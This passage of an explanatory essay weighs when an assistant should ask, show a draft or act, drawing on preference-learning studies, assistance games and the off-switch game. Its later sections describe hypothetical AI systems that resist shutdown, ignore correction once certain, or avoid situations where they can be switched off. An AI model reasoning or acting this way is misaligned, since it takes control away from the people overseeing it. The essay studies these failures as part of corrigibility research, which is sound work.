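A question costs q, and a is the chance that the person can answer it. If she can, assume that her answer prevents the error. If she can't, the assistant acts as it would have done anyway. The expected cost of asking is therefore q + (1 − a)C, which is less than C whenever

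q < aC.

Suppose p = 0.3, u = 0.1, k = 2, d = 20 and q = 0.5, where k, d and q are in minutes of the traveller's time. If there is no lasting harm, C = 0.3 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.14 minutes.

| Lasting harm (h) | Cost of acting (C) | Chance she can answer (a) | Value of asking (aC) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.8 | 0.91 | Ask |
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.3 | 0.34 | Show a draft |
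| 60 | 17.34 | 0.8 | 13.87 | Ask |
| 60 | 17.34 | 0.3 | 5.20 | Ask |

When mistakes do no lasting harm, the assistant should ask only if she has at least a 44% chance of being able to answer. She can probably say what time she needs to arrive, but for an experience feature, such as the style of a hotel, she may have to see some options first. Questions are more valuable when errors go unnoticed. If the chance of an error going unnoticed (u) rises above about 20%, asking is worthwhile even when the chance that she can answer (a) is only 30%, provided the question is about what might go wrong.

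In the last row, asking is better than acting, but there is a 70% chance that she can't answer, so the expected loss is still 0.5 + 0.7 × 17.34 = 12.6 minutes. Showing her the complete booking and waiting for her approval would be much better. If she spots an error before the purchase, there is no lasting harm, so the loss falls to 1.14 minutes plus her reading time. When a decision is permanent and hard to judge in the abstract, the assistant should therefore prepare a draft and ask before making it final.

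The rule also assumes that her answers are right. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of situations and chose the one where they would rather have AI draft an email. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not predict their choices at all. The effort of writing the email predicted them best. An assistant that asked these people when to help might have drafted their urgent emails and left them the laborious ones. The variable *a* should therefore be the chance of a correct answer, and a misleading answer can be worse than none if it replaces a good default.

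An assistant could use experience to estimate some of these numbers, such as how often the traveller rejects its proposals and how long she takes to fix them. Estimating u would be difficult, because unnoticed errors leave no record.

### Asking first, then adapting

An assistant that makes many similar decisions for one person doesn't need to apply such a rule to each one separately. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a method that asks questions at the start and then returns to the user if its performance drops.

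The method begins with about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which the user would prefer. For instance, someone who wants a drink with a sandwich could have iced tea, water or coffee. A language model looks for ways the options differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about those the user has not yet mentioned. After at most ten questions, it writes the user's preferences as numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".

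CLIPR then uses these rules to make decisions, and the user accepts each one or says what she would have preferred. At regular intervals, it compares its latest accuracy with its average so far. If the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, then when accuracy falls below 65%, the language model decides whether to ask another question and whether to change the rules. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

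Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30, using 55 ambiguous kitchen requests. They compared it with GATE, which interviews the user and relies on the transcript, and CIPHER, which infers preferences from the user's corrections.

| Method | How it learns | Accuracy, familiar kinds of request | Accuracy, new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | Questions, then feedback | 84.0% | 87.3% |
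| GATE | Questions | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | Corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

This is one of the few studies to compare asking, correcting and a combination of the two with real people. The combination did best, and participants found it less effortful and frustrating. But its lead over GATE on new kinds of request was too small to be significant. The methods also differ in other ways, such as CLIPR's use of written rules drawn from the conversation, which could explain some of its advantage on familiar requests. The study also kept the preferences fixed across the three methods, so it doesn't show which method works best when people change their minds.

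In simulations, the check on new rules protected CLIPR from bad feedback. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted its own preferences, CLIPR accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the check.

CLIPR may save people less effort than it appears to. It asks few questions, but it needs the user's verdict on every decision. In the simulations, those verdicts came from an answer key. If a real user stopped giving them, CLIPR could not detect problems. It also checks mainly for drops in accuracy, so after the first two checks, it may never ask about a rule that was wrong from the start. CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable, and Hyk and Saisubramanian designed the later questions to repair mistakes from the first interview, not to track changes in preferences.

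### One plan for asking, acting and being corrected

CLIPR follows a sequence that its designers fixed, whereas in an *assistance game* the system decides when to ask and when to act. The two players, a person and an assistant, share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016 under other names, including "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

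A question in such a game is one of the assistant's possible moves. It takes time but may reveal something about the goal. Building part of a house makes progress, and the assistant also learns from the person's reaction, such as tearing down a wall. Under the best plan, the assistant chooses among these moves by how much each is expected to add to the shared reward by the end of the game. It may therefore show an early draft mainly to learn from her reaction.

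Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two programs to collect objects on a grid. Only one, the "principal", was told which kind to collect. When each move by the principal deducted 0.4 points, the pair averaged 3.6 points, of which the assistant earned 3.2. The principal alone averaged 1.2. An assistant given the goal from the start would have raised the pair's total only to 4.0. In other versions of the game, assistants learned to seek information and ask questions, although nobody had programmed them to. People who took the principal's place also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it.

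Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each block that brings the building closer to the plan earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. The researchers then trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and used these predictions to search for good actions.

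Working with a simulated builder, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones itself.

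These players could see a transparent blueprint of the house as they built it, so they knew what they wanted. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break blocks, so it could not ask questions in words. The study therefore supports using assistance games to learn a hidden but fixed goal from someone's actions, but it does not show that such games help people whose preferences are still forming.

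Other researchers have begun to study people who are still learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people tried options to learn which they preferred. An assistant usually helped, but one that assumed people already knew their preferences could do worse than no assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change between rounds. It also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in an "adaptive" setting, which in this kind of theory usually means that later rounds can depend on what the assistant did earlier.

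### Why would a system accept correction?

The discussion so far has assumed that the person is free to correct the system. But a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that a system has a reason to accept correction if it is trying to satisfy a person's preferences and is unsure what they are.

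In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. Neth illustrates this with another of Russell's examples, in which an assistant considering an expensive hotel treats its value to the user as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But if the assistant proposes the hotel, the user will accept only if its value is positive. There is a 60% chance of this, and the average value is then 30, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

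The difference of 8 comes entirely from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average value of −20. If the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. If it is certain that she wants the hotel, proposing is worth no more than booking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always decides in line with her own preferences, the robot never loses by letting her decide, and it gains whenever it is uncertain what she will decide.

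Because real people make mistakes, the argument depends on how uncertain the system is. Suppose the user sometimes rejects a hotel she would like or accepts one she would dislike. Neth calculates that the more confident assistant should book without asking if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, while the less confident one should let her decide unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

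Sometimes a system should not defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it will then be bad at choosing what to propose, which is a bigger problem when it has many options.

The game also leaves out the burden of interrupting someone. If a question lowers the user's payoff by more than 0.5, the more confident assistant should book the hotel without asking, even if the user never makes mistakes. Developers should therefore distinguish between asking for approval and allowing correction. An assistant can book a refundable hotel without asking and still let the user cancel it.

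### When the uncertainty runs out

The main objection, set out in *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that a system that accepts correction because it is uncertain may stop doing so once it has learned enough. If a person's behaviour shows what she wants, the system can watch her until it has learned everything it can. It then has no reason to defer to her and will pursue its best estimate of her preferences. If it foresees this, it may already resist being switched off, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

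This can cause harm if the system ends up with the wrong answer, which may happen when it is uncertain about the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but finding out would not make it reconsider making paperclips.

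Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a mathematical example in which a programmer has accidentally reversed a sign. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on a preference it does not know:

| | If the preference is type 0 | If the preference is type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty system | 2 | 54 |
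| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty system is uncertain which type of preference the person has, but it rates the risky action as better for both types. A shutdown instruction can only give it information about her type, so it ignores the instruction. If there is a 10% chance of the programming error and each type is equally likely, the system loses 50 in 5% of cases, which makes it worse on average than having no system.

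Carey then considers a system with a built-in rule that it must shut down when told to. The person can now get an average of 0.9, because she can stop the system whenever it is faulty. But the problem returns if the faulty system finds a way to avoid situations where she can give the instruction. Rewarding the system equally for shutting down and for continuing is also unreliable, because it will still avoid the off switch if it gains even slightly by doing so.

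Defenders of assistance games can reply that the fault lies in the system's starting assumptions. If these leave open the possibility that people dislike paperclips, the system can learn that they do. Defenders can add that preferences change, so a system that knows a traveller may still be forming her tastes can never be sure it has finished learning about her. But both replies require designers to anticipate what the system might get wrong, and the reason for letting people correct it is that designers can't.

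There may be other ways to make a system accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such an agent could let people switch it off even if it were certain about its goal.

Neth points out that nothing in the design of current language models obviously makes them maximise expected utility, so these results may not apply to today's assistants. The results are still a good reason not to rely on an assistant's own judgement about when to stop. A traveller should be able to cancel a purchase through the airline or her bank, whether or not the assistant agrees that it made a mistake.
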